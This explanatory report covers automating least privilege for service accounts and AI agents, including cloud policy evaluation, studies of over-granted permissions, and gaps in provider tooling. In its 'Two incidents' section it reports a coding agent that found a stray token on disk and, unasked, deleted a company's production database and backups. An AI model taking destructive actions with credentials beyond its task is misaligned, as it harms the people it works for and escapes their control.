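# Automating least privilege for service accounts and AI agents

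## What are non-human identities, and what does least privilege ask of them?

A non-human identity is an account or credential that software, rather than a person, uses to access other systems. A nightly backup, a website that reads from a database and an AI agent that files support tickets each need one, because the systems they call use it to control whether they get access and what they can do. Each of an identity's permissions allows one operation on one resource or set of resources, such as reading a certain folder or deleting rows from a certain table. Least privilege is the principle that an identity should hold only the permissions its work requires.

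Least privilege is tedious to follow because somebody has to find out what each program needs and revise the answer whenever the program changes. IBM's *The practitioner's guide to non-human identities* gives a ratio of 50 non-human identities to every human user. The guide does not tie that figure to a particular survey, and the ratio depends heavily on what is counted, but few companies could review all of theirs by hand. This has led to interest in automated tools that read logs and policies, pick out access that looks unneeded, and propose or carry out its removal.

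### Accounts, keys, roles and agents

IBM's list of non-human identities includes service accounts, API keys, bots, connected devices and AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Non-Human Identity Security Starts With This Simple Question* (2026) counts something as a non-human identity only if it can prove who it is and be authorised to use resources. That definition would exclude API keys, which are strings of characters that programs send with their requests, because a key is just a credential, like a person's passport.

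The distinction between a key and an identity matters because replacing a key changes who can use an account's permissions but not the permissions themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a security team that finds an exposed API key in a code repository, replaces it and closes the ticket. The service account behind the key may still have broad access to production systems, and perhaps nobody knows who owns the account. People often count keys as identities anyway, which does little harm when each account has only one key.

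Service accounts are the oldest kind of non-human identity. A service account is the identity under which a program or scheduled job runs. The program often proves its identity with a static secret, a password or key that stays valid until someone changes it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US standards agency, points out that a static API key does not establish identity, since any person or program that has the key can make the same calls.

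Newer kinds rely less on stored secrets. Code running in a container may have a workload identity that lasts only minutes, which it proves with a signed token or a certificate. Cloud providers attach identities to virtual machines, and some devices keep a private key inside a chip that does not export it. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program can also take on a role for the length of a session, using temporary credentials. According to AWS (2025), the party making the request is then the session rather than the role itself. In most other systems, a role is only a named set of permissions that an administrator can grant, but an AWS role also has an identity.

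AI agents are the newest kind of non-human identity. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions for tasks such as sending an email or querying a database. Microsoft built a separate type of identity for agents because, according to its *What are agent identities*, ordinary application identities are designed for long-lived applications with known owners, whereas an automated workflow might create and destroy agents thousands of times a day.

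Microsoft describes an agent identity in Entra, its identity directory, that has no credentials of its own. A template called a blueprint holds them instead. When the agent calls a tool, the service that hosts the agent presents the blueprint's credentials to Entra, which issues a token for that particular agent. The host exchanges this token for one that works only with the service the agent is calling, such as a storage service. The host then sends the new token with the call, and the storage service checks the agent's roles before it answers. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that an attacker who obtains one blueprint's credentials may be able to affect every agent identity associated with it.

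### Checking a request

Authenticating the caller is only the first step in an access check. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* then has AWS gather the details of the request to see which policies apply, and evaluate those policies. A policy is a written set of rules that grants or denies permissions. It filters requests by their attributes, which Advanced Web's *AWS IAM deep dive* shows are a short list, chiefly who is asking, for what action, and on what resource.

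Suppose a company has a reporting job that runs under an AWS role named monthly-report. A statement in a policy on the company's storage might read:

```
"Effect":    "Allow",
"Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/monthly-report" },
"Action":    "s3:GetObject",
"Resource":  "arn:aws:s3:::sales-records/*"
```

The principal is the identity, and the long strings are full names in AWS's format. The statement lets the reporting job fetch any file in the storage area, or bucket, called sales-records. AWS allows the job to fetch the March figures because the request matches the statement's identity, action and resource. A request to delete them fails because AWS denies anything that no policy allows. Administrators often attach a policy to the identity instead of the resource. Such a policy omits the principal line because it applies to the identity it is attached to.

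An explicit denial overrides any permission. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* gives the example of Carlos, who has full access to a bucket named after him but is denied access to any bucket with "log" in its name. When he tries to save a file to his logs bucket, AWS finds the denial and refuses the request without evaluating further. His request to save to the bucket named after him succeeds.

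The asterisk in the sample policy is a wildcard, which can let a short policy grant broad access. In EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, `ec2:Describe*` covers every action whose name begins with Describe, and `ec2:*` covers every action, as Policy Sentry's *IAM Policies* explains. Training material from Salesforce includes an administrator policy that allows `*` on `*`, meaning every action on every resource.

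Ready-made roles and policies save the same kind of effort. AWS writes and maintains managed policies, which Hava's *AWS IAM Policies and Policy Structure* contrasts with the ones customers write. On Microsoft's cloud, an administrator who wants an agent to read and write files in a storage account can give it a role called Storage Blob Data Contributor, and Microsoft lists several more roles for common uses. If the agent only ever reads files, that role also lets it write them, because Microsoft designed the role for a typical customer and not for this particular agent.

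One consequence for any tool is that no single document need show what an identity can do. Within one AWS account, policies on the identity (*I*) and policies on the resource (*R*) add up, so a permission in either is enough. A permissions boundary (*B*), which is an upper limit set on an identity, and organisation-wide limits (*O*) then cut the total down to what they also allow. Explicit denials (*D*) come off whatever is left. Roughly, then, the permissions an identity really holds are

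((*I* ∪ *R*) ∩ *B* ∩ *O*) − *D*

where ∪ means "in either" and ∩ means "in both". It is only rough. A resource policy that names a role's session directly, for example, can grant access that the boundary omits, so a tool that reads the formula too literally will get some identities wrong.

### Granted, used and needed

In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder gave least privilege its standard wording, that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when a privilege may have been misused.

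The idea is slightly older. In *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, an informal note about an early time-sharing system, Saltzer (1973) credits it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer wanted designers to rule out even potential connections between programs that didn't need them, so a permission can breach the principle even if nobody uses it. He found no case where the principle seriously conflicted with what the system was supposed to do. He thought most violations came from short-term programming convenience. A wildcard permission written to get a project moving fits that description.

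Let *G* be the permissions granted to an identity, *U* the permissions it has used during some observation window (the period of past activity that a tool examines), and *N* the permissions it needs for its work. Over-grants, *G* − *N*, are permissions the identity holds but does not need. Under-grants, *N* − *G*, are permissions it needs but does not hold, so legitimate work fails. Least privilege requires *G* = *N*, with no over-grants or under-grants.

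A tool can observe *U* but not *N*, which depends on the job's purpose and on what the job will have to do later. The usual shortcut is to treat *U* as *N* and remove *G* − *U*, the permissions that were granted but not used. This creates under-grants when the work needs permissions that it did not use during the observation window. It also leaves over-grants in place when permissions were used but not needed, for example because old code lists every table at start-up or because a thief has been using the program's key.

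Take the reporting job again, now with six permissions. An engineer runs a clean-up tool in October with a window of 90 days.

| Permission | Used in the last 90 days? | Needed? | Result of removing everything unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sales records | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Write to the reports folder | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Email the finance team | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Read last year's ledger | No | Yes, every January | One under-grant created |
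| Delete sales records | No | No | One over-grant removed |
| Read payroll records | No | No | One over-grant removed |

The changes removed the job's two over-grants but created one under-grant. A tool scored by the number of permissions removed would get credit for three successes. The 90-day log could not have revealed the mistake, because it showed no use of the ledger, the deletion right or the payroll records.

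The two kinds of error are also noticed at different times. An over-grant causes no trouble and can go unnoticed in normal use until a bug or an attacker uses it. An under-grant usually produces an error message and a complaint at once. Saltzer and Schroeder relied on this asymmetry when they argued for denying access by default. The ledger job is an exception because it runs normally through November and December and breaks in January, when whoever approved the change may no longer connect it to the failure.

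### Keeping permissions in step with the work

Because *N* is hidden and keeps changing, least privilege needs ongoing maintenance. This starts with an inventory of the identities and their owners. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends drawing it up before a new application goes live, and recording what each identity may do and which event should trigger its removal. A tool then observes what each identity uses and proposes a smaller policy. Someone tests the proposal against the work the identity is known to do, applies it, and watches for requests that now fail. Then the cycle repeats. How often depends on the identity. A quarterly review makes sense for a service account, but no review interval makes sense for a container identity that lasts a few minutes.

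The process has to be repeated because a policy that was exactly right can become wrong even if nobody edits it, for instance when the code changes. If a new release of the reporting job saves its output in a different folder, the job lacks permission for the new folder and keeps its permission for the old one, which is now an over-grant.

An agent's work may also change. In a July 2026 post, Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first task looks read-only. The team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access, so it grants broader access than it intended and moves on. Microsoft recommends regular access reviews and a new approval whenever a workflow changes materially.

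The provider's list of permissions also changes. AWS's *IAM JSON policy element reference* notes that the actions a policy can include depend on what each service offers. Providers keep adding services and features. If AWS introduces a new EC2 action whose name starts with `Describe`, every identity with `ec2:Describe*` gets permission to use it immediately. A policy that lists its actions one by one will not cover the new action, so a program updated to call it will fail.

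### Whose permissions does an agent use?

For a service account, *G* belongs to the account. For an AI agent, it depends on whose permissions the agent is using. An agent may act under its own identity, with no user involved, and its access then depends on the roles and other permissions that administrators have given that identity. Microsoft gives the example of a background agent that summarises system events overnight. An agent may also act on a user's behalf, which is called delegated access. The user signs in, and the hosting service exchanges the user's token for one that carries both the agent's identity and the permissions the user has delegated. The agent can then reach only what the user is entitled to reach and has agreed to share. For example, a support agent with delegated access reads the tickets that its current user may read.

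Under delegation, *G* changes with the user, so the same agent has a small *G* when it serves a clerk and a much larger one when it serves the finance director. Delegation usefully stops the agent from exceeding the user's access, but it does not reduce *G* to what the task needs. A request from the director to summarise one spreadsheet may give the agent most of the director's access.

In its post, NIST says people commonly give an agent their own login instead of delegating access, and objects that this destroys accountability because the agent can then impersonate them. Microsoft finds that even in companies with proper agent identities, teams often fail to settle whether an agent is acting under its own identity, a user's, or a mixture. After an incident, the logs may then show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call.

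Sharing an identity among agents also blurs *G*. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, all the unpublished agents in a project use one identity. Its permissions have to cover the needs of every agent, so an agent that needs only some of them is over-granted the rest. When a developer publishes an agent, Foundry gives it a separate identity. None of the shared roles carry over, so an administrator has to grant the agent's roles again. This is extra work, but it is also a chance to grant only what the agent needs, if those needs are known. In a NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable when it is deployed.

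## How much unneeded access do they hold, and what harm does it do?

Measuring over-grants requires an estimate of what access each program needs, and published figures differ mainly because researchers estimate this in different ways. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) estimated it from the source code of applications on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small pieces of code, called functions, in response to events such as web requests or file uploads. Each function runs under an AWS role, which it may share with the application's other functions.

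### Estimating need from code

In October 2025 Yeboah-Duako and Datta searched GitHub for repositories tagged "serverless" and found 167,290. Of these, 5,227 had been created since 2014 and had at least ten stars. Within that group, 1,273 used the Serverless Framework, a deployment tool whose configuration file can list an application's permissions. These repositories contained 3,363 applications that the researchers' software could parse. The researchers excluded most of the applications because they did not run on AWS, used an unsupported programming language or declared no policy, and the analysis failed on another 97. The final sample was 789 applications with 1,293 functions.

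Their tool, PrivLess, uses static analysis, meaning it reads the code without running it. It follows each function's calls into the rest of the application, collects every request to an AWS service and looks up the permission each request needs. For example, fetching a file from S3, AWS's file storage, needs `s3:GetObject`, but fetching a particular version of the file needs `s3:GetObjectVersion`. AWS doesn't publish a complete table matching requests to permissions, so the researchers assembled one from its documentation, programming libraries and managed policies.

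PrivLess then adjusts its estimate to fit the developer's policy. It drops any permission the developer did not grant, on the assumption that the application already works, so the study cannot detect under-grants. It also keeps some granted permissions for which it found no request, provided that the function uses the same AWS service and the permission matches how the function reads or writes. This makes PrivLess more likely to overlook an over-grant. But it can also miss requests that pass through third-party libraries and then report a needed permission as excess.

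As a check, the researchers tried to deploy five of the applications with both the original and the reduced policies. One would not deploy, and they report results for 31 of the functions in the other four. Of these, 29 behaved the same under both policies on an AWS emulator, and 21 did on AWS itself. Deployment problems explain nearly all the shortfall on AWS, and the researchers attribute only one failure to the reduced policies. However, each total includes six functions that failed under both policies. That leaves 15 functions shown to work with the reduced policies on AWS, which is thin support for an estimate covering 1,293.

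PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 of the 789 applications (47.7%). Counting every action that a wildcard covers, developers had granted 538,390 permissions, and PrivLess identified 1,896 of them as necessary. By that count, 99.65% could be removed. The paper's introduction gives averages of 418.75 permissions granted and 1.55 required, while its results section gives 683.37 and 2.40. The larger pair matches the totals divided by the number of applications. The smaller pair is close to the totals divided by the number of functions and may have been calculated that way. Both pairs are a poor guide to the typical application, since the median was 9 permissions granted and 1 required.

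### Wildcards and shared policies

Wildcards account for most of the gap between the averages and the medians. The 184 applications with a wildcard in their list of actions held about 98% of all the permissions in the study.

| Applications | Number | Average permissions granted | Possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wildcard actions | 605 | 14.72 | 61.78% |
| Some wildcard actions | 184 | 2,877.62 | 98.69% |
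| One policy shared by all functions | 699 | 738.89 | 73.97% |
| A separate policy for each function | 52 | 23.23 | 41.35% |
| Both shared and separate policies | 19 | 1,089.47 | 88.20% |

The 73.97% reduction for the 699 applications with one shared policy is presumably some average across applications, since it can't be a share of the group's total permissions. Those applications held about 516,000 permissions between them, and the whole study found only 1,896 that were necessary, so well over 99% of the group's permissions must be excess.

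Applications with a separate policy for each function had less unneeded access, but there were only 52 of them. Developers who write separate policies probably also choose permissions more carefully, so separation may not explain the whole difference.

One application in the sample shows how sharing a policy adds unneeded access. Its five functions create, list, get, update and delete tasks in a single database table. All five share a policy with six permissions, for a total of 30 grants. Each function needs only one permission, so 25 of the 30 grants (83.3%) are over-grants. No function needs `dynamodb:Query`, so deleting it from the shared policy would remove five over-grants. Removing the other 20 would require separate policies, because at least one function needs each of the remaining permissions.

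Under the shared policy, an attacker who takes control of the list function through a malicious library can delete or overwrite every task. If the function had only `dynamodb:Scan`, the permission it needs, the attacker could still read every task but could not change any.

Saltzer blamed most violations of least privilege on short-term convenience, and the researchers' other case studies fit that explanation. A code-sharing site gave all ten of its functions every S3 action, although only one function uploads files. A photo application gave 18 functions seven permissions for an image-recognition service that none of them calls. In a restaurant-ordering application, 517 of 570 grants were for CodeDeploy, which release tools use but the running functions do not.

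Counting actions also doesn't show how many resources each action covers. A policy that lets a function read files from every bucket adds one permission to the count, the same as one that lets it read from a single bucket. Of the 789 applications, 630 used a wildcard to name resources, and 354 of those allowed some action on any resource in the account.

Some unneeded permissions are more dangerous than others. A privilege-escalation permission lets a program gain further access, for instance by taking on a more powerful role. Yeboah-Duako and Datta report that 18.8% of applications hold such permissions unnecessarily, but by their own counts, 93 of the 789 applications hold them and 19 need them. That leaves 74 applications (9.4%) that hold them unnecessarily, and even all 93 would be only 11.8%. Another 12 applications had permissions that could help an intruder avoid detection, such as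 permission to switch off AWS's activity log, and none needed them.

These numbers may not carry over to private companies, whose systems could be better or worse than the sample. The sample contains a starter template and a Twitter clone, and a policy in a public repository may never have protected anything valuable. A company may review its policies before deployment, or cap them with permissions boundaries and organisation-wide limits that PrivLess does not examine. It may also have many service accounts that nobody has looked at for years, which a study of Lambda functions would not include.

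### Defaults and recorded use

A much higher figure comes from GitHub workflows, the scripts that build, test or release a project when something happens in its repository. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and called 99.8% of them over-privileged. They counted a workflow as over-privileged if its developers had not added a setting to change GitHub's default, which at the time gave workflows write access to their repository. Only about 900 workflows had such a setting. The researchers did not estimate what access each workflow needed.

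The researchers argued that most automated builds only need to read code. But some workflows have to write, for example to publish a release. The sample probably contains more than the usual share of these, because the researchers found repositories by looking for events created by the account that workflows use to act on GitHub. The 99.8% figure is therefore good evidence that developers rarely change a default, but weaker evidence of how many workflows have access they don't need.

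Later work suggests that more developers now set permissions. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found no permissions setting in 71.2% of a sample of roughly 380 workflows. Some of these may not have had write access, since a repository's own settings can restrict the default.

*Granite* (2025) comes closer to comparing permissions with need. It covers the permissions that each step requires in 12,915 jobs from 500 popular workflows. GitHub gives a job one set of permissions for all its steps, so a step that only reads code may also hold the write permission that a later step needs. This happened in 5,986 jobs, or 46.3% of the total and 97% of those with more than one step. As with the five functions that share a policy, a developer who lists exactly what the job needs will still give most of its steps more access than they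 need.

Microsoft's widely quoted figure is based on recorded use. Its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* drew on more than 500 risk assessments across AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, and found that identities used 1% of the permissions granted to them. Workload identities, which include applications, virtual machines and scripts, used under 5%. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* put the share at 2% for all identities and 3% for workload identities.

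In the notation of the previous section, this is *U* as a share of *G*, so the reporting job's access to last year's ledger would count as excess for most of the year. Broad grants also lower the figure. Microsoft found in 2023 that more than half of identities were "super admins", with every permission on every resource. The three clouds offered over 40,000 permissions, so an identity with all of them would have to use more than 400 to reach 1%.

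That proportion of administrators may not be typical. Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) found that only one in 20 machine identities on AWS had full administrator rights. Microsoft and Entro looked at different customers, and both sell products that address the problem they describe.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites the 1% and 99.8% figures as evidence that organisations rarely achieve least privilege. Both figures suggest this, but neither compares permissions with what the work requires. For AI agents, the paper gives an example but no measurement. An agent that connects to GitHub with a common type of token can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository.

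### How many identities are there?

The size of the problem also depends on how many non-human identities a company has. Published estimates vary widely, and IBM's ratio of 50 per human user falls within their range. BetaNews' *Non-human identities present a major security risk* reports 20 to 1 from the analyst firm ESG, and TechTarget's *Benchmarking non-human identity solutions in 2025* (2025) gives just over 17 to 1 for large enterprises. The security company Delinea puts the ratio at about 46 to 1, according to CIO Dive. Its competitor ManageEngine puts it at 100 to 1 or more, according to TechIntelPro's *ManageEngine Study* (2026), and Entro at 144 to 1.

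Much of the variation comes from what each publisher counts. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) gives a ratio of 109 to 1, but it includes secrets, certificates and tokens along with service accounts, so it could count one account with three keys as four identities. AI agents make up 79 of the 109, and without them the ratio would be 30 to 1. BetaNews' *Machine identities outnumber humans 40,000 to one* (2025) repeats a far higher figure from Sysdig, another security company, which presumably counts very short-lived identities, such as those of containers.

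The methods also differ. Palo Alto Networks surveyed 2,930 security decision-makers, probably few of whom had made an exact count. Of those asked, 84% thought their organisation could at least moderately improve its awareness of what access its connectors and service accounts have. According to Cabra's *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl*, Entro analysed 27 million non-human identities in companies' systems.

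Even a direct count can produce more than one ratio of workload identities to human ones. In its 2024 report, Microsoft counted 174.3 million workload identities and 34.5 million human ones across its customers' clouds, or about 5 to 1. The report also gives a ratio of 10 to 1, and 50 to 1 for small and medium-sized businesses. These may be averages of each company's ratio, which would count small and large companies equally.

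All these publishers except the analyst firms sell software for securing or managing identities, so a high number helps their marketing. A company estimating its review work would learn more from its own inventory.

### Two incidents

In July 2025 an attacker used excess permissions to get malicious code into a release of the Amazon Q Developer extension, an AI coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to an "inappropriately scoped GitHub token" in the configuration of CodeBuild, the company's automated build service.

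According to a companion bulletin from AWS (2025), the attack starts when an outsider submits a proposed code change and an automated build runs it. The outsider's code copies the repository token from the build machine's memory. The stolen Amazon Q token had write access, so the attacker could commit malicious code to the repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. A syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, and AWS says the code changed no customer's systems. AWS revoked the token and released a clean version.

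The attacker could not have committed the code with a read-only token. They could still have stolen the token, because CodeBuild needs a credential to fetch the source and the attacker's code was running on the same machine. A stolen read-only token gives an attacker little when the repository is public, as this one is, but it would expose the source code of a private repository. If a later step in the release needed write access, AWS would have had to give that step a separate token and keep it out of builds that run outsiders' code.

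The other incident involved an AI agent and no attacker. In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, who posts as lifeof_jer, blamed Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, with a single request to the cloud provider Railway. The founder says that PocketOS had created the token it used only to add and remove web domains, and did not know that the token also allowed deletion.

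Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and sent the request directly to Railway's API. Customers had 48 hours to undo a database deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

If the token had covered only domains, Railway would have refused the deletion. The agent could still have used the token for something nobody had asked for, and a wrong change to a domain can take a website offline. A narrower token would also have made no difference if the agent had found another token that PocketOS used to manage databases. The 48-hour delay covers that case too, because it applies to every deletion, including those the caller has permission to make.

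## What data does a tool need before it can tighten permissions?

PocketOS needed a list of everything its token allowed, because a log of past use would probably not have shown that the token could delete a database. A tool that tightens permissions needs that list for every identity. It also needs data on who owns each identity, what the identity has done, which permissions its requests required, and which other identities it can act as. Cloud providers hold most of this data, but their tools leave parts of it out, and some of the gaps lead to wrong recommendations.

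### Identities and their owners

A tool can't review an identity that is missing from its inventory. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud looks for excess permissions in Azure, AWS and Google Cloud, so its inventory would not include a token from a smaller provider, like the one PocketOS had from Railway.

Owners are harder to find than accounts, because a cloud provider can list its accounts but may have no record of who is responsible for them. The owner of a reporting job, for example, can explain that it reads last year's ledger every January. Without an owner, the recommendation to remove the job's access to that ledger goes to someone who has to guess whether the job still needs it.

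AWS recommends tagging every role that a company creates for AI agents, with a tag such as "Usage: Agent". A security team can then list its agent roles across all accounts and find those without a permissions boundary. But AWS also warns that developers often run coding assistants under their own administrator roles or under production roles. Those roles would not have the tag, so the list would miss some of the agents with the broadest access.

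### Every grant

A grant can come from a policy on the identity, a policy on the resource, or a higher level. For example, a Google Cloud role granted on a folder applies to every project in that folder. If a tool misses a grant, its recommendation may have no effect. Suppose the reporting job can delete sales records under both its own policy and the bucket's policy. If a tool reads only the job's policy and an engineer removes the permission it flags, the job will still be able to delete the records.

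AWS's "last accessed" reports give the date an identity last tried to use each service. AWS bases them only on the identity's own policies, leaving out policies on resources, permissions boundaries, organisation-wide limits and limits on a single session. A report can therefore omit access that the identity has and include access that a boundary blocks.

Google's tool for recommending smaller roles has different gaps. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, it ignores access control lists, which specify who may use a resource, and the separate permission system in Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers. It also skips any grant with a condition attached, such as an expiry date. Conditions are one way to tighten a grant, so an administrator who has already added one gets no recommendations for tightening that grant further.

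In June 2025 AWS announced a tool that starts from the resource instead. IT Brew's *How AWS IAM stays busy behind the scenes* (2025) reports that the tool uses automated reasoning (here, logical deduction from the policies) to combine several policy types and determine which roles and users can access the resource. Because this kind of analysis uses policies rather than logs, it can find access that nobody has ever used.

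The list of grants also has to be current, since a provider can change a managed policy without the customer doing anything. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe how, in December 2021, AWS accidentally added `s3:GetObject` to a managed policy for its support service. AWS had intended the policy to allow access only to metadata, but the new permission allowed access to the contents of files.

### A record of activity

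AWS records activity in CloudTrail, which separates management events from data events. Management events are mostly administrative, such as creating or deleting a database. Data events are operations on a resource's contents, such as reading a stored file. CloudTrail logs management events by default but not data events, according to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*.

Switching on data events only partly solves the problem. AWS has a feature that drafts a policy from an identity's CloudTrail logs, but AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* says the feature does not identify individual actions among data events. The reporting job mostly reads and writes files in S3, and these operations are data events. The draft should list S3 as a service the job has used, but an engineer would have to choose the S3 actions and replace placeholders with the bucket names. An engineer in a hurry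 could allow every S3 action on every bucket, which may be the policy the company was trying to replace.

AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas* limits each draft to 90 days, 100,000 log files and 25 GB of data, or about 1,100 files and 280 MB a day over the full period. A trail collects events from the whole account, so a busy account could probably exceed these limits even if the role under review does very little. The engineer can choose a shorter period, but the draft will then miss more of the role's occasional work.

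Companies that use AWS Control Tower, a service for setting up and governing many accounts, can't use the policy-drafting feature with their main logs. Control Tower stores those logs in a separate account and prevents customers from changing the permissions on them. These companies are presumably large, with many identities to review.

Logs can also make an identity appear to need more than it does. AWS includes denied requests when it drafts a policy. If an intruder with the reporting job's credentials tries to create a user and AWS refuses, the draft could include permission to create users, which the job never had. Similarly, when a program calls `testIamPermissions` to check which permissions it holds, Google counts every permission in the check as used. A program that checks at start-up whether it can delete files will keep that permission even if it never deletes one.

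### A catalogue of requests and permissions

CloudTrail logs and source code contain requests, whereas policies contain permissions, so a tool needs a catalogue that maps requests to permissions. A request and its permission often have the same name, but not always. The security company Duo gives the example of `ListBuckets`, a request that lists an account's S3 buckets and requires the permission `s3:ListAllMyBuckets`. A tool that copied the request's name into a policy would fail to grant the required permission.

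Some requests also need extra permissions depending on their parameters. For example, a request to store a file may need permission to use an encryption key, but only if it specifies one. Yeboah-Duako and Datta combined six methods to build the catalogue that PrivLess uses.

Five of the methods vote on which permission a request needs. A permission gets three votes if it appears in AWS's reference list of valid actions, and three more if AWS's engineers have noted it in machine-readable descriptions of the service. It gets two votes if its name matches the request's name. A mention in the written documentation, or a match with one of the researchers' rules about parameters, adds one vote. The permission with the most votes wins. Four or more votes count as high confidence, and two or three as medium. A name match alone therefore gives medium confidence, but if the permission is also in the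 reference list, it has five votes and high confidence. The sixth method looks for permissions that cross from one service to another, and gives them less weight if the two services never appear together in AWS's managed policies.

PrivLess adds a conditional permission only when the code includes the parameter that triggers it. A tool that works from logs needs the parameters to make the same decision, so logs that record only request names are not enough.

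A call's parameters also identify the resource. *ALPS* (2026), another static-analysis tool for serverless functions, translates a call to `putObject` into the permission `s3:PutObject`, then traces the variables that hold the bucket and file names so it can limit the permission to the files the function uses. This would be harder if the file name came from a user's request, since the name would not be in the code.

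### Chains between identities

An identity may be able to act as another identity and use its permissions. Let *A*(*i*) be the set of identities that identity *i* can act as, directly or through others, including *i* itself. Its full reach is then

*R*(*i*) = the union of *G*(*j*) for every *j* in *A*(*i*)

where *G*(*j*) is the set of permissions granted to identity *j*. Suppose a build account can impersonate a deployment account, which can impersonate a database administrator. The build account may hold only a few permissions and use all of them every day, so a tool that compares *G* with *U* would find nothing to remove. But an attacker who takes over the build account could delete the database.

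Google looks for such chains between projects. It flags a role if it includes one of six impersonation permissions and belongs to a service account from a different project. It then reports which accounts that service account can impersonate, and whether it has done so in the last 90 days. These criteria would miss a chain that stays within one project. Google also doesn't recommend removing an impersonation permission that is in use, because it can't tell whether that would be safe. The links most useful to an attacker may be ones that legitimate software uses every day, and somebody has to review those by hand.

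On AWS, one such link is `iam:PassRole`, which lets an identity hand a role to a service. AWS gives the example of Alice, who has no access to S3. If she can pass a role with S3 access to a service, the service can work on S3 for her.

CloudTrail has no entries for `iam:PassRole` because AWS checks this permission during other requests, and it is not a request itself. AWS's policy-drafting feature therefore leaves it out. If an engineer drafts a policy for a deployment tool from its logs, the new policy may let the tool create Lambda functions but not assign roles to them, so the next deployment will fail. However, the log entry for creating a function includes the role that the function received, so a tool that tightens permissions could infer that the deployment needed `iam:PassRole`.

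### Microsoft's changes in 2025

A tool's findings can depend heavily on its data, as Microsoft's experience with Entra Permissions Management shows. The product compared granted and used permissions across the three large clouds. Its main metric was the Permissions Creep Index, which Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* describes as a measure of how much damage an identity could cause.

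The index ran from 0 to 100, and Microsoft's *View key statistics and data about your authorization system* classifies a score of 68 or more as high. The score combined the number of resources an identity could reach with the high-risk permissions it held but did not use, such as permission to change or delete data. An unused right to delete files in a thousand buckets would therefore raise the score more than the same right in one bucket.

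Microsoft stopped selling the product on April 1, 2025. That day, Goldstein (2025) promised in *The Future of CIEM in Microsoft Defender for Cloud* that Defender for Cloud's permission features would remain fully available. On October 20, *11 days remaining* (Dadzie, 2025) still listed the index among the features that Defender customers could keep. Support for the product ended on November 1. On December 2, Microsoft's *What's new in Defender for Cloud features* announced that the index would also be removed from Defender's recommendations.

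According to the same notice, Defender would identify inactive identities by their unused role assignments instead of their sign-ins. A sign-in is evidence that an identity is active, but not that it uses all its roles. A service account might sign in every night to use one role and never use two others. Defender would also look back over 90 days instead of 45, and would not classify identities less than 90 days old as inactive.

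On AWS, Microsoft limited the inactivity check to identities whose permissions Defender could evaluate reliably, dropping those of serverless functions and virtual machines. A later version of the notice adds that Defender can assess people who reach AWS through a company login only if the customer supplies CloudTrail logs. Microsoft released a preview of the CloudTrail connection on December 17, but it collects only management events, so it does not cover reads of stored files.

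Microsoft warned customers that the number of recommendations might change. Defender had stopped checking Lambda functions for inactivity, so fewer warnings about them after the update did not necessarily mean they were safer. Leaving out identities that a tool can't judge is better than guessing, but the tool should list them as unassessed so that nobody assumes they are fine. The old index could overstate risk because it compared permissions with recorded use, and a gap in the logs could raise the score of an identity that was using all its permissions.

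### What agents add

To tighten an AI agent's permissions, a tool needs a record of the agent's tasks even if it has a complete record of its cloud requests, because the same request may be necessary for one task and wrong for another. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise open complaints and the agent deletes 40 old ones. A tool that used only the cloud log would keep the agent's permission to delete because the agent had used it. If the log also contained the task, a reviewer could see that the agent had not needed the permission.

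A tool therefore needs the task as the user gave it, the user's identity, each tool call with its arguments, and a link from each tool call to the cloud requests it caused. The arguments matter because some agent tools are very general. Many agents reach their tools through servers that use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The MCP server that AWS runs lets an agent call more than 15,000 AWS APIs, including through a single tool called `aws___call_aws`. That tool's name gives almost no indication of which permission a call needed.

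AWS's sample log entry for this server includes the tool call's exact parameters, the response, the resource and a session ID. It does not include the user's instruction, which the agent's own software would have to record. If the user signed in through OAuth, a standard for giving an application limited access, AWS also records an ID that connects later requests to that sign-in.

How a tool call maps to a cloud request depends on how the agent connects to the cloud. AWS describes several ways to connect, which appear differently in CloudTrail.

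| How the agent reaches AWS | Mark on the cloud request | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Through an MCP server that AWS runs | AWS adds the server's name | The company must switch on logging of data events |
| Through an MCP server that the company runs | None directly, but the company's code can tag the session | Someone must match each request to its session, and altered code could add false tags |
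| Through a shell command or script | None | The request looks like the developer's own |

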